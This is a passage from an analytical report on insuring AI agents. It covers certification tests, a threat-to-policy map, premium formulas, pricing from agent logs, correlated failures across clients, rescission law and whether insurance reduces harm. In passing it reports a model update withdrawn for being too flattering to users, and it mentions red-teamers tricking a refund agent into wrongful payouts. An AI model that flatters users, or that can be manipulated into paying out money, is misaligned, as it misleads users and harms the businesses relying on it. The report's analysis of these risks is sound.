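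A retailer that builds its own agent with ElevenLabs' software also can't assume that ElevenLabs' insurance covers it. ElevenLabs estimates that such agents start up to 75% of the way towards certification, so each client still has work to do. One client, whose agent answers questions about property, finished in four weeks. The retailer would have to add its refund policy and payment tools, which are the parts most likely to cause wrongful refunds. Before relying on the insurance, the retailer should ask whether the policy names it as an insured party and whether the tests covered an agent that can send money.

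This is still much more evidence than a questionnaire provides. The insurer could see results from thousands of trials, and ElevenLabs had a financial reason to submit to them. To judge whether the tests made the agents safer, outsiders would need to know how many tests the agents failed at first, what ElevenLabs changed and how the agents did afterwards.

### A map of 55 threats and 26 products

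To show how these policies and exclusions fit together, Leung and colleagues compared each of 55 threats, such as invented answers, prompt injection and deepfake fraud, with 26 insurance products or exclusions. Of these 26, fourteen were products that named AI, six were traditional policies, and six were actual or expected exclusions. Three people judged each combination separately, using AI to help find and check sources, and discussed any disagreements.

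| Public position on the threat | Combinations | Share of all 1,430 |
|---|---|---|
| Names or clearly includes it | 243 | 17.0% |
| Silent or unclear | 127 | 8.9% |
| Excludes it | 91 | 6.4% |
| No position, or not relevant | 969 | 67.8% |

Of the combinations with any position, 53% showed cover. Leung and colleagues treat their count of covered threats as an upper limit because they used public descriptions instead of signed policies. If an insurer's website mentioned hallucinations, they counted hallucinations as covered, but the contract might add a high deductible or require a human to check every answer. The figure therefore doesn't mean that insurers would pay 53% of claims.

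Broadly worded products from AIUC (44 entries), Coalition (41), Armilla (30) and Testudo (22) also make up more than half of the 243 entries for cover. Munich Re has only 12, but its promise to pay when performance falls below an agreed number is more precise than a general promise to cover agent failures. A buyer who chose the policy with the most entries might therefore get a less useful one.

The number of products covering a threat is also a poor guide to how often it occurs. In a companion study, researchers compared the same threats with 3,054 publicly documented incidents. Seven products covered model drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, but none of the incidents involved it. Only three products covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Public records probably miss a lot of model drift, because problems such as a slow rise in wrongful refunds don't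 make the news. Insurers would need clients' logs to find out how common it is.

The map is most useful for finding gaps in cover. No insurer claimed to cover losses from staff using AI tools without permission. No product explicitly covered the combination of private data, untrusted input and outside communication that the rule of two forbids, and none covered the combined losses of many insurers if a widely used model failed. The map shows the market in May 2026, so it leaves out CFC's June changes and Cowbell's policy for agents.

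### What CSIS wants governments to do

CSIS argues that for many businesses, an activity they can't insure is effectively prohibited. That is true where a client or regulator requires insurance, but otherwise the retailer can run its refund agent and pay for any mistakes itself. The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey are more optimistic about cover, arguing that existing policies already pay some AI claims and that a specialised market will develop, as it did for cyber risks.

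CSIS replies that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and makes four proposals to speed things up for AI:

- **An incident database.** The US standards agency NIST would collect voluntary, anonymous reports, and a new law would require reports of severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure.
- **A working group of regulators.** State and federal officials would recommend how broad exclusions should be, map the resulting gaps, and set a deadline for insurers to state whether each type of policy covers AI.
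- **A federal backstop.** Private insurers and then an industry fund would pay for a catastrophe before the government did.
- **Licensed verifiers.** Governments would license independent organisations to check AI systems, and speed up work on standards for those checks.

The database could supply information that no single insurer has, but a list of incidents isn't enough to estimate a failure rate. Fifty reports of duplicate refunds would be far more worrying if agents had handled 100,000 conversations than if they had handled a billion. Companies would also have to report how much they use their agents.

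The deadline for insurers would do the most to reduce disputes. Lloyd's imposed a similar rule for cyber risks, in stages from 2020. CSIS accepts that some insurers would respond by excluding AI, but a retailer that knows it has no cover can buy some or lower its agent's spending limit. The backstop is less urgent, and CSIS proposes preparing it now but waiting for better data before putting it into effect. It cites a possible design with about $500 million of private cover and an industry fund in the low tens of billions of dollars.

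The proposal for licensed verifiers needs the most caution. Fathom, the non-profit that developed the idea, funded the CSIS paper. Connecticut has passed a law that lets it license up to five verifiers in a voluntary pilot from July 2027, and courts there will give the verifiers' findings a defined weight as evidence. A bill in Ohio would go further and presume that a verified company isn't liable, unless the victim has clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct, misrepresentation or concealment. Evidence of ordinary carelessness wouldn't be enough, so even a weak certificate could protect the company.

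The law professor Gabriel Weil objects that companies would choose and pay their own verifiers, creating the same conflict of interest as at the credit-rating agencies. CSIS answers that the state would license the verifiers, and that the Connecticut and Ohio measures ban verifiers' staff from owning shares in the companies they check. These safeguards help, but auditors in Gujarat were dishonest even though they risked losing their licences.

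Connecticut's law requires the University of Connecticut to evaluate the pilot and recommend whether to make it permanent. The university could repeat a random sample of the verifiers' tests without warning, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, and compare the results.

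## Turning test results into premiums and policy conditions

An insurer that asks for test results has to turn them into a price. Insurers price house and car policies mostly from past claims. If five in every 1,000 similar houses burned last year, about as many will probably burn next year, because houses change slowly. AI agents change much faster. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles about every four months, so it would double about three times during a one-year policy. The client may also switch models or raise the agent's spending limits during that year. Claims data also arrive late, since lawsuits often end months or years after the incident.

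AIUC's analysis of public data suggests that old claims could mislead insurers. Between 2023 and 2025, its index of incidents involving leading AI models roughly doubled each year, while its index of use grew by about 350% a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80% in two years, and an insurer that applied the 2023 rate to 2025's use would have expected about five times as many incidents as occurred. Trout and colleagues consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions. They also think the worst incidents have become more expensive, so premiums based on old claims could be too low as well as too high.

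A test measures the current agent in the client's own set-up. Nuclear insurers in the 1970s priced a new technology in a similar way. They had very few accidents to learn from, but they employed engineers who inspected the plants. They expected a serious incident about once in 400 reactor-years, which turned out to be roughly right, while a government report of the time expected one in 20,000 reactor-years. A plant inspection stays valid for longer than a test of an agent, though, because nuclear plants change slowly.

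Benchmark scores can't replace such a test. Besides the weaknesses described earlier, they don't show whether many clients' models fail together, as the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re has objected (Rosanes, 2026, *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*). Insurers that lack this information charge extra to cover their uncertainty.

### The pricing formula

Trout and colleagues propose this formula:

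premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) / (1 − profit margin)

The first three terms multiply to give the expected loss. For a refund agent that made three wrongful refunds in 5,000 test conversations, this is $400 × 0.06% × 200,000 = $48,000 a year. The other three terms adjust that figure. Trout and colleagues don't give values for them, but the simplest reading is that each equals 1 for an average client and more than 1 for a riskier one.

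| Term | Meaning | Source | Value for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Cost of a failure | Past incidents, including similar human mistakes; red teaming for the worst case | $400, from the retailer's records |
| Probability | Chance of failure per use | Performance evaluation | 0.06%, from the test |
| Exposure | Amount of use | Usage records, ideally from the model provider | 200,000 conversations a year |
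| System | Design and safeguards | Audits and the insurer's judgement | A guess |
| Sector | How costly mistakes are in the client's industry | The insurer's judgement | A guess |
| Accumulation | Chance that many clients fail together | The insurer's judgement | A guess |
| Profit margin | Share of the premium kept as profit | The insurer's choice | Included in the 35% below |

Red-team results can make the expected loss look too high. If testers trick the agent into paying out $5,000 and the insurer uses that figure as the severity, the expected loss rises to $600,000 a year, although the typical wrongful refund still costs $400. The worst case is more useful for deciding how much cover the client needs than for setting the premium.

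An insurer can count the same safeguard twice when it applies the system term. Trout and colleagues cite discounts of up to 25% for cyber clients with excellent security and about 40% for the safest nuclear plants. But if the refund agent's safeguards were running during the test, the 0.06% already reflects them. A further discount makes sense only for safeguards against dangers the test did not measure, such as a daily spending limit that would contain a rare fault.

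The formula allows for profit but not for the insurer's costs, which include brokers, claims staff and any tests it pays for. Suppose costs and profit together take 35% of the premium. With the three guessed terms set to 1, the premium is $48,000/0.65, or about $74,000. If each of those terms could be 25% lower or higher, the same test result could produce a premium from $31,000 to $144,000.

### What more testing is worth

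A cautious insurer might price the agent at the upper bound of the expected annual loss instead of the best estimate. With three failures in 5,000 trials, that bound is about $124,000, so the premium would be $124,000/0.65, or about $191,000. If a test of 50,000 conversations found 30 failures, the best estimate would still be $48,000, but the upper bound would fall to about $65,000 and the premium to about $100,000. The extra 45,000 trials would save the retailer about $91,000 in a year, so they would be worth buying at less than about $2 each.

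They probably cost more than that, because the staff time for each conversation comes to $3.33. But the first extra trials save much more than the last ones:

| Trials | Failures | Plausible loss a year | Premium at the upper bound | Saving per extra trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3 | $124,000 | $191,000 | |
| 10,000 | 6 | $95,000 | $146,000 | $9.00 |
| 20,000 | 12 | $78,000 | $120,000 | $2.61 |
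| 50,000 | 30 | $65,000 | $100,000 | $0.65 |

At $3.33 per trial, the retailer should double the test to 10,000 conversations, but not to 20,000 unless it can share the cost or reuse the result next year. The extra trials may also show a higher failure rate and raise the premium.

The first 5,000 trials are worth the most. Without a test, an insurer that can't tell good agents from bad would expect to lose $440,000, the average across them, and would charge a premium of about $677,000.

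Pricing at the upper bound is a simplification. If an insurer covers hundreds of separately tested agents, some tests will understate the risk and others will overstate it, and these errors will largely cancel out. The insurer could then charge each client closer to $74,000, plus an allowance for errors that don't cancel out, such as those caused by a flaw in the test method.

Even at $74,000, the retailer would pay $26,000 more than it expects to lose. Paying for routine mistakes is usually cheaper than insuring against them. With a deductible of $124,000 a year, the retailer would cover ordinary wrongful refunds itself, and the insurer would pay mainly if the test was wrong or the agent got worse. The premium for that cover should be much lower, but the insurer would have to base it on the chance that the test result was misleading, which the test can't measure.

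Tests are also weak evidence about rare, large losses. For the $2 million data leak described earlier, a 3% annual chance implies a premium of about $92,000, and a 1% chance about $31,000. The $61,000 difference would more than cover a vendor's $25,000 bill for testing and repairs, if the insurer believed the work had reduced the risk to 1%. No affordable number of trials could prove that reduction, so the insurer would have to judge from the attacks that succeeded, the repairs and the agent's hard limits.

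### Pricing from an agent's logs

An insurer could also set prices from records of an agent's real work. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, tried this with traces, which are logs of each step an agent takes. They score each action as

action risk = irreversibility × (weighted sum of four other scores).

The method scores each action for irreversibility. Reading a file scores 0, so it adds no risk, while permanently deleting one scores 1. Four other scores measure how much the action affects, how uncertain the agent's choice is, when the action comes in the task, and how clearly the log would tie any harm to the agent. The method converts the scores for the whole task into a probability of failure, then combines that probability with the value of what the customer could lose and the terms of the policy.

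In one example, an agent repairs a program and then updates a company's live database. The estimated chance of failure is 5.9% before the update and about 22% after it. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453. The $12,324 premium consists of the expected loss with 5% added, 30% of the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, and a $50 fee. A rule that paused the agent whenever the estimated chance of failure was about to pass 15% would have taken effect before the update.

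Xu and colleagues tested the method on 25,000 simulated tasks for four types of customer and on 1,000 real logs from coding agents. In the simulation, a single price for all customers differed from the expected loss by an average of $17,700 per task, while prices based on traces differed by $569. More accurate prices did not prevent losses, and on the real logs the average loss in the worst 5% of cases fell only when the method also triggered checks before risky actions. With these checks, it fell by 72%, to about $3,100, and the method intervened on 18.8% of tasks. A simpler rule that intervened whenever the agent used a dangerous type of tool did so on 25.7% of tasks and left that average loss at about $5,000.

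These losses are hypothetical because insurers have not yet built up a claims history for agents. The researchers instead wrote rules that assign a dollar loss to each task. In the simulation, they generated both the traces and the losses from the same hidden failure probability, so the traces were bound to predict the losses well. Real logs were much less informative. On 5,000 of them, the method's risk score achieved 0.637 for distinguishing failed tasks from successful ones, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The $569 error therefore shows how well the method could work if real logs were as informative as the simulated traces.

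An expert reviewed 300 of the labels the rules produced and accepted 295 unchanged, which suggests that the rules are sensible but doesn't confirm the dollar amounts. Xu and colleagues present the results as a comparison of pricing methods, not as rates an insurer could charge. They also limit the method to agents with a defined job and fixed permissions, because an agent that can do anything has no comparable history. The refund agent would qualify, but almost all the real logs came from coding, so its insurer would have to recalibrate the method with refund data.

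### When many clients fail together

Pricing each agent accurately doesn't protect an insurer from accumulation risk, the chance that one cause produces losses at many insured companies at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 retailers like this one for a premium of $100,000 each. After costs and profit, it has $65 million for claims and expects to pay $48 million. Then the provider of the model they all use releases a faulty update that raises every agent's failure rate to 1% for a month. Each retailer loses about $63,000 more than usual, and the year's claims reach $111 million.

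Insurers normally reduce risk by adding clients, but that doesn't work here. Xu and colleagues prove that if a shared fault has probability *q* and adds an average of *d* to each client's loss, the standard deviation of the average loss per client never falls below

*d* × √(*q*(1 − *q*)),

however many clients the insurer has. With a 5% chance of the faulty update, this is about $13,700 per retailer. If the retailers' failures were unrelated, it would be only about $140 for 1,000 retailers and would keep shrinking as more joined.

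Three model providers have more than 80% of the business market, according to Trout and colleagues, and problems that affect many customers at once have already occurred. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after a week because it had made the model too flattering. According to *AI Catastrophe Risk*, by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, three days after its release. The model didn't return until 1 July. Many developers keep a second provider's model as a backup. This keeps the agent running, but on a model that the test may not have covered.

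Testing one agent can't measure accumulation risk, because the agent's failure rate is the same whether other clients' agents fail on the same day or on different days. An insurer could learn something by running the same scenarios on many clients' agents and counting how often they fail together, but this wouldn't reveal the effect of a future update. The insurer also needs to know which clients depend on which model. Laux and colleagues at the risk-modelling company CyberCube point out that a scan from outside can show that a company uses Claude but not what it uses Claude for. The broker Lockton Re and the AI insurer Armilla advise insurers to look for shared models across all their clients, according to Asia Insurance Review.

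For now, insurers mostly protect themselves with low limits and exclusions. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, cited by Leung and colleagues, argues that insurers can absorb one client's very large loss but can't easily price a provider's mistake that hits many clients at once. Trout and colleagues recommend excluding losses caused by failures of the underlying model, including answers the model invents.

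That exclusion could remove much of the cover the client wants, because many of an agent's mistakes begin with the model. When the refund agent misreads a return date, the insurer could blame the model while the retailer blames the vendor's instructions. Trout and colleagues suggest settling such disputes by running the same prompt on the model without the vendor's software, but the model may answer differently each time, so one run would be weak evidence.

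An insurer could instead cover model failures but limit its total payment for any one event. With a limit of $20 million for the faulty update, each of the 1,000 retailers would recover $20,000 of its extra $63,000 loss. The insurer could also restrict how many of its clients depend on one model. If only 300 of the 1,000 used the faulty model, the year's claims would be about $67 million, just above the $65 million available. The insurer would struggle to get the share much below 30%, because there are so few large providers. It can pass some of the remaining risk to reinsurers, which insure insurers, but the reinsurers' other clients may depend on the same models.

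### Holding the client to the evidence

A premium based on test results is fair only if the results are true and the agent has not changed since it was tested. Insurers enforce both requirements through the application and the conditions of the policy. If the client breaks its promises, the insurer may refuse a claim, cancel the policy from then on, or rescind it, treating it as though it had never existed.

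*Travelers v. International Control Services*, a 2022 cyber insurance case, shows how severe rescission can be. International Control Services (ICS), an Illinois electronics manufacturer, had a $1 million policy from Travelers that began in April. On its application, ICS had said that it required multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity in addition to a password, for privileged access to its systems. In May, criminals attacked ICS with ransomware. Travelers then alleged that ICS had used multi-factor authentication only on its firewall and not on its servers, which the criminals had attacked (Reed Smith, 2022). In July, Travelers sued to rescind the policy, arguing that it would not have sold the policy had it known.

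In August, ICS agreed to let Travelers rescind the policy. The policy became void "from its inception", and the agreement ruled out cover for "any person or entity", according to Insurance Journal (2022). No court decided whether ICS had misstated the facts. Taft's *Cyber Insurers Look To Rescind Policies After Large Claims* suggests that Travelers might have struggled to persuade a jury, because the form's question did not specifically mention servers.

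Questions about tests of agents can be just as ambiguous. Suppose an insurer asks, "Has the agent passed at least 5,000 tests?" A vendor whose agent passed 250 scenarios 20 times each could honestly answer yes, and the insurer could later argue that it had expected 5,000 different scenarios. Both sides are safer if the application includes a full test report like the one the retailer's contract should require. The vendor then only has to promise that the report is complete and, as far as it knows, accurate.

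The last qualification matters to a retailer that relies on its vendor's report. In Illinois, an insurer can rescind a policy over a sufficiently important misstatement, even if the client didn't mean to deceive. Without the qualification, the retailer could lose its cover if the vendor made up the results.

Because agents change, the policy also needs to require new tests. Trout and colleagues suggest testing every three months and auditing in two rounds, with time for repairs in between. A client that fixes its problems would keep its terms, while one that doesn't would pay more or lose the chance to renew. They also suggest that an insurer could refuse a claim if a certificate has lapsed. Armilla's policies already require continuing assessments of the model's quality, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge*.

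A strict retesting condition can let the insurer refuse a claim for a loss that had nothing to do with the missed test. For example, the retailer's test might be a week late when a thief uses a stolen password to take customer data, which the test wouldn't have prevented. The policy could let the insurer refuse only claims for losses that the test might have helped prevent. It could also require a new test within a set number of days after the retailer learns of a model update, since the retailer can't test for a change it doesn't know about.

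British law offers a milder remedy for false statements than rescission. Under the Insurance Act 2015, if a business misstates a risk, but not deliberately or recklessly, and the insurer would have covered it at a higher premium, the insurer can reduce claim payments in proportion to the premium shortfall. Suppose the retailer mistakenly reports 50,000 trials instead of 5,000 and is charged a premium of $100,000 instead of $191,000. The insurer could then pay 100/191 of each claim, so the retailer would receive about $262,000 on a $500,000 claim instead of nothing.

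### Who pays the victims

Rescission also affects people who never saw the application. In the battery fire described earlier, the family next door suffers $2 million of harm. If the vendor is a start-up with $400,000 in assets and a $2 million policy, the insurance should cover all of it. But if the vendor exaggerated its test results and the insurer rescinds the policy, the family can recover at most $400,000 from the vendor. They would have to seek the other $1.6 million from the retailer or bear the loss themselves.

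An insurer is most likely to rescind a policy over exaggerated test results when the insurance is most needed, because a vendor with a badly tested agent has the most reason to exaggerate, and its agent is also more likely to hurt someone. The insurer may have little reason to check the results before selling the policy if it can check them after a large claim and rescind.

The retailer can protect itself by asking to be a named insured on the vendor's policy, with wording that preserves its own cover if the vendor lied. The family can't do this, so the law has to protect it. In the European Union, a motor insurer generally can't refuse to pay an injured person because the policyholder made false statements when buying the policy. It has to pay the victim and can then try to recover the money from the policyholder. A similar rule for agents that can injure people would raise premiums, because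 insurers would sometimes pay for risks that clients had hidden. It would also give insurers a strong reason to verify test results before selling a policy.

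## Whether insurers' demands reduce harm

An insurer that verifies test results before selling a policy can set a fairer price and turn away the worst agents, which protects the insurer but not necessarily anyone else. If a vendor whose agent fails the test buys a policy from a less careful insurer and keeps selling the same agent, the agent will ship just as many wrong batteries.

In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor who specialises in insurance, and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, expect insurers to do very little to make AI safer. They argue that data about AI incidents are scarce and soon out of date, partly because companies prefer to hide their failures. Most insurers also don't employ the technical experts needed to judge whether a company's system is safe, and won't want to pay for them while competing for clients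 in a growing market. In their view, insurers will therefore set premiums mainly by a client's size and industry. This can keep an insurer solvent, but a company that spends $100,000 on testing will pay the same premium as a similar company that spends nothing. Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to require incident reports, audits and tests instead of waiting for insurers to do so.

Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that insurers can make AI safer under the right conditions. Trout's premise is that the leading AI companies take too little care, because they are racing for customers, competitors can copy their safety research, and a large enough disaster would bankrupt them before they had paid for the damage. An insurer that has to pay for the disaster, and isn't in the race, has better reasons to insist on precautions. Trout also thinks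 the lack of claims data matters less for AI than it did for nuclear power, because an insurer can cheaply attack a working AI system to see how it fails.

Trout works at AIUC, which would gain if governments and buyers accepted this argument. AIUC did not fund the underlying research, which Trout finished before joining the company.

Trout argues that even a crude premium would help, because it rises as a company uses AI more, which discourages excessive use. For refund agents, the average expected loss of $440,000 a year is $2.20 per conversation. If an insurer charged every retailer that amount, some would use their agents less. But the expected loss per conversation is $0.40 for agent A and $4.00 for agent B. The premium would discourage use of the safer agent as well as the riskier one, and no retailer would save on insurance by switching from B to A.

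The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), the longer paper behind the reply, finds the most room for improvement in rare catastrophes that harm outsiders, and much less in small, frequent product failures, because unhappy customers already give companies a reason to fix those. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers can guarantee an AI system's performance in narrow areas where companies have used it for some time, as Munich Re's aiSure policy does. Most liability cover for AI agents falls between these two cases.

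### Moral hazard

Insurance can make a company less careful, because the insurer pays for the damage. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's demands make the company more careful by a larger amount than the cover makes it less careful, and that depends on how careful the company would have been without insurance.

The battery fault described earlier has a 10% chance of causing $2 million of harm, and the vendor can find and repair it for $100,000. The table shows the cheapest choice for two vendors if courts always make the vendor pay.

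| Vendor's assets | No insurance | Full cover at a flat premium | Full cover, with a premium based on testing and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | Repairs the fault, to avoid an expected loss of $200,000 | Leaves the fault, because a repair saves it nothing | Repairs the fault, to save up to $200,000 in premium |
| $400,000 | Leaves the fault, because its own expected loss is only $40,000 | Leaves the fault | Repairs the fault, to save up to $200,000 in premium |

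Even the best insurance only brings the richer vendor back to the level of care it would have taken without insurance. Insurance makes the start-up safer only if the premium reflects whether it has made the repair, and the start-up won't buy such a policy unless a client or a law requires it.

A deductible can also restore some of the incentive to take care. If the richer vendor had to pay the first $1 million of any loss, the repair would save it an average of $100,000, just enough to cover the cost. The start-up can't pay $1 million, so a deductible of that size would mostly leave victims without full compensation.

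### The record of cyber insurance

In 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security asked a group of experts how to help the cyber insurance market grow. Officials hoped insurers would learn from claims which precautions worked and reward clients for adopting them. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) write in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that the market grew, but insurers mostly didn't offer those rewards. Insurers still rely mainly on questionnaires, and most set prices by revenue and industry. Schwarcz and Wolff also recount that a surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many clients' premiums.

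In the longer paper, Trout attributes the heavy losses of 2020 and 2021 largely to the COVID-19 pandemic, when companies hurriedly moved staff to remote work, and notes that cyber insurance has otherwise been profitable. In 2017, the year of the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, American insurers' claims came to only 32.4% of their premiums. That figure shows that insurers charged enough in total, helped by exclusions and low limits, but not that their clients became harder to attack.

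Trout and colleagues offer more direct evidence by comparing the loss ratios (claims as a share of premiums) of the 20 largest cyber insurance groups in the United States. The quarter of insurers with the lowest ratios averaged 29%. The gap between them and the quarter with the highest ratios grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, during the ransomware surge. Trout and colleagues attribute part of the gap to insurers choosing clients better, requiring security controls and advising clients on how to prevent losses.

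However, ranking insurers by their results always produces a gap between the best and the worst. If 20 equally good insurers had loss ratios that varied only by luck, with a standard deviation of 22 points, the best five would still average about 53 points less than the worst five. Luck is unlikely to explain why some insurers do well year after year, but higher prices could. An insurer with $600,000 in claims that raises its premiums from $1 million to $1.5 million cuts its loss ratio from 60% to 40% without preventing any attacks. An insurer could also do well by choosing clients that were already secure.

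Trout and colleagues also cite a survey of German businesses from a report by Allianz, which sells cyber insurance. Cyber losses at insured businesses rose by about 70% over four years, while losses across the economy rose by 250%. The survey could have produced the same figures even if no insurer had changed any client's behaviour, because companies that buy cyber insurance may worry more about security than those that don't, and insurers reject some of the worst applicants.

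Independent researchers mostly doubt that insurers' demands reduce harm. Talesh and Cunningham (2021), whom Trout cites, found that new technology and data had changed how insurers advertise and set prices, but that the effect on what insurers do was "largely symbolic". Insurers' claims records also often omit which safeguards a client had in place, which makes it hard to study which required controls prevent losses. Schwarcz and Wolff explain that the lawyers whom insurers supply after an attack sometimes keep this information out of the records, in case it helps someone sue the client. Trout agrees, and says that some lawyers have stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the client. The insurer may then pay less in claims while the weakness that let the attackers in remains.

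Multi-factor authentication is probably the best argument that cyber insurers' demands reduce harm. The Tech Policy Press article *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers' nervousness about cyber risk with making it standard. Insurers eventually agreed to require it, which gave many companies a strong reason to adopt it. But software companies and government agencies were recommending it too, so its spread doesn't show how many attacks insurers prevented.

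### Electrical goods, fires and nuclear plants

Older kinds of insurance have a better reputation. American property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which AIUC takes as its model, in 1894. Insurers and shops came to expect UL's mark on electrical products, and electrical codes later required some of these products to be certified by UL or a similar body.

UL's more recent work shows how long this process can take. In 1995, it studied a device that cuts the power when it detects dangerous sparking in a circuit. It published a standard in 1996, and the US electrical code required the device from 1999. American home fires involving electrical failure fell from more than 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019. The device probably contributed, but so did other improvements in wiring and appliances. By then insurers no longer funded UL, so the example is better evidence about good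 standards than about insurers' demands.

Fire insurers also reward precautions by whole towns. Verisk's ISO division scores American communities from 0 to 105.5 on their fire departments, water supply and emergency communications. Property owners in towns with better scores pay lower premiums, which gives voters a reason to support a better fire service. A related schedule scores how well towns adopt and enforce building codes, using more than 1,200 pieces of data. The National Institute of Building Sciences estimated that adopting up-to-date codes saves $11 for every $1 spent. This is good evidence that the codes are worth adopting, but it doesn't show how many towns adopted them because of the discounts.

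Nuclear insurers base their discounts on engineers' safety reports, and American Nuclear Insurers adds a surcharge when its inspections find problems. Trout reports that the insurer's ratings agree reasonably well with the findings of the government regulator and the industry's safety institute. Inspectors can therefore tell safer plants from more dangerous ones. Serious incidents have fallen by more than 90%, but the regulator and the institute were inspecting the same plants, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from insurers.

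Malpractice insurance for American anaesthetists contrasts with cyber insurance. Insurers and the doctors' professional society pooled confidential claims, worked out what had gone wrong and published safer practices. Doctors who adopted them paid 15–25% less for insurance. Deaths from anaesthesia fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. Better equipment also helped, but doctors at least learned something from other doctors' claims.

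### Studies that separate cause from selection

A few studies come closer to isolating the effect of insurance. Jin and Vasserman (2021) studied American drivers who let their insurer monitor their driving in exchange for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than average, and they became 30% safer when monitored. A simple comparison of monitored and unmonitored drivers, like the German comparison of insured and uninsured businesses, would have mixed this improvement with the difference that already existed.

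Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011) studied leaks from underground fuel tanks. When one American state closed its public clean-up fund, tank owners had to buy private insurance at prices that reflected the condition of their tanks. Leaks fell by more than 20%, as owners closed or replaced the tanks most likely to fail.

Other results are less encouraging. Cohen and Dehejia (2004) found strong evidence that car insurance makes drivers less careful. Trout reviewed the evidence on pollution insurance and concluded that the insurance tends to reduce rare, serious accidents, but does little about frequent, minor pollution and sometimes makes it worse. The retailer's wrongful refunds are frequent and small, so on this evidence insurance is unlikely to reduce them much.

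An AI insurer could run a better study than any of those in cyber insurance. It could offer free quarterly tests and repair advice to a random half of its clients and compare their losses with the other half's. If 10% of clients normally make a claim each year and the tests cut this to 7%, the insurer would need about 1,350 clients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few AI insurers are likely to have that many. But if they graded a sample of each client's conversations instead of waiting for claims, they would see far more failures and would need fewer clients.

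### Conditions for success

Insurers seem most likely to reduce harm under five conditions, which nuclear insurance meets much better than cyber insurance does.

| Condition | Nuclear liability | Cyber | AI agents in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The insurer bears large losses | Yes, up to a high limit | Partly | Partly |
| It can measure precautions | Yes, through inspections | Poorly through questionnaires, better through scans | Yes for common failures, but not for rare disasters |
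| The risk changes slowly | Yes | No | No |
| Insurers face little price competition | Yes | No | No |
| Clients have to buy cover | Yes, by law | Only if a client or lender requires it | Only if a client or lender requires it |

People in the industry told Trout that insurers give disproportionate attention to policies with limits above about $100 million. The specialised AI policies described earlier have maximum limits of $25 million to $50 million, and most clients need far less. A policy that covers a 1% chance of a $2 million data leak costs about $31,000. The insurer sets aside $20,000 of that for expected claims, which leaves about $11,000 for all its costs and profit. It can't pay $40,000 for a full test, so it has to rely on one that the vendor or a large buyer has already paid for.

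A liability insurer also loses money only when courts hold its clients responsible, so it has little to gain from preventing accidents if victims rarely win. Weil and Arnold (2025) warned a California policy group that insurance probably won't make AI companies pay for the harm they cause unless the law makes them liable for it.

**Measurement** is the condition AI agents meet best. A tester can run a refund agent through thousands of conversations, whereas a nuclear insurer can't cause accidents to measure the risk. But Trout sees the most scope for insurance in rare catastrophes, which such tests reveal the least about.

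**Pace of change.** UL's sparking device took four years to get from research to the electrical code. At the pace Trout and colleagues report, the length of task an AI agent can complete would double 12 times in that time. Cyber insurers have adapted to fast change by continuously scanning clients' systems and using data from cloud companies. Trout and colleagues propose similar arrangements with model providers, which could tell an insurer when a client changes model, switches off a safety filter or starts letting its agent take more high-impact actions. The insurer would then know when to ask for a new test, though not whether the agent had become worse. Clients would have to agree to the data sharing.

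**Competition.** Insurers can win clients by asking fewer questions. Schwarcz and Wolff report that many cyber insurers kept their questionnaires because brokers and clients disliked more thorough assessments. Insurers can also undercut a competitor that has paid for testing. If one insurer pays $26,000 to test a retailer's refund agent and helps to fix it, another can read the report and offer the retailer a lower premium the next year, because it has no testing costs to recover.

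Trout and colleagues propose that reinsurers set minimum requirements for the insurers they support. They think this might have helped cyber insurers spread multi-factor authentication earlier and reduce the surge in ransomware. A monopoly would also stop insurers from competing to demand less of their customers, but Trout warns that a single liability insurer might prefer to keep industry standards low, because courts often judge negligence by what is normal in an industry. Strict liability would remove that incentive.

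**Compulsory cover.** Trout proposes a law that would apply only to the few most advanced model developers. Each would have to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, and couldn't buy it from its own subsidiary. Few ordinary insurers would sell such a policy, so Trout hopes the developers would form a mutual, an insurer owned by its clients. The mutual would profit from making all of them safer. If the developers didn't form one, the government could make insurers provide the cover jointly.

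Trout expects much less from a law requiring many developers and deployers to buy smaller policies that cover a wide range of harms. Insurers would compete on price, wait for claims and spend little on each client. In a later report, Trout and colleagues are more hopeful about ordinary agents, but only if insurers share incident data, standards and tests. Until insurers do, the retailer's own acceptance test is more likely to make its agent safer than its insurer's application form is.

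### Excluding the risk instead

Many insurers now have the option to exclude AI agents from coverage rather than inspect them. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, argues that insurers should instead cover AI on condition that clients manage its risks properly. It uses cyber insurance as its model and claims that good security lowers premiums. That is true of some insurers, but Schwarcz and Wolff's account suggests that it isn't typical. The article's proposed conditions include adversarial testing and a lot of documentation, but an insurer that asked only for the documents would learn little about how the agent behaves.

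Exclusions can reduce harm. In the 1990s, insurers excluded losses caused by the Y2K bug, a fault in how old software handled dates after 1999, and pressed their clients to fix it. A client without cover has no moral hazard, which is why the richer vendor in the battery example repairs the fault when it has no insurance.

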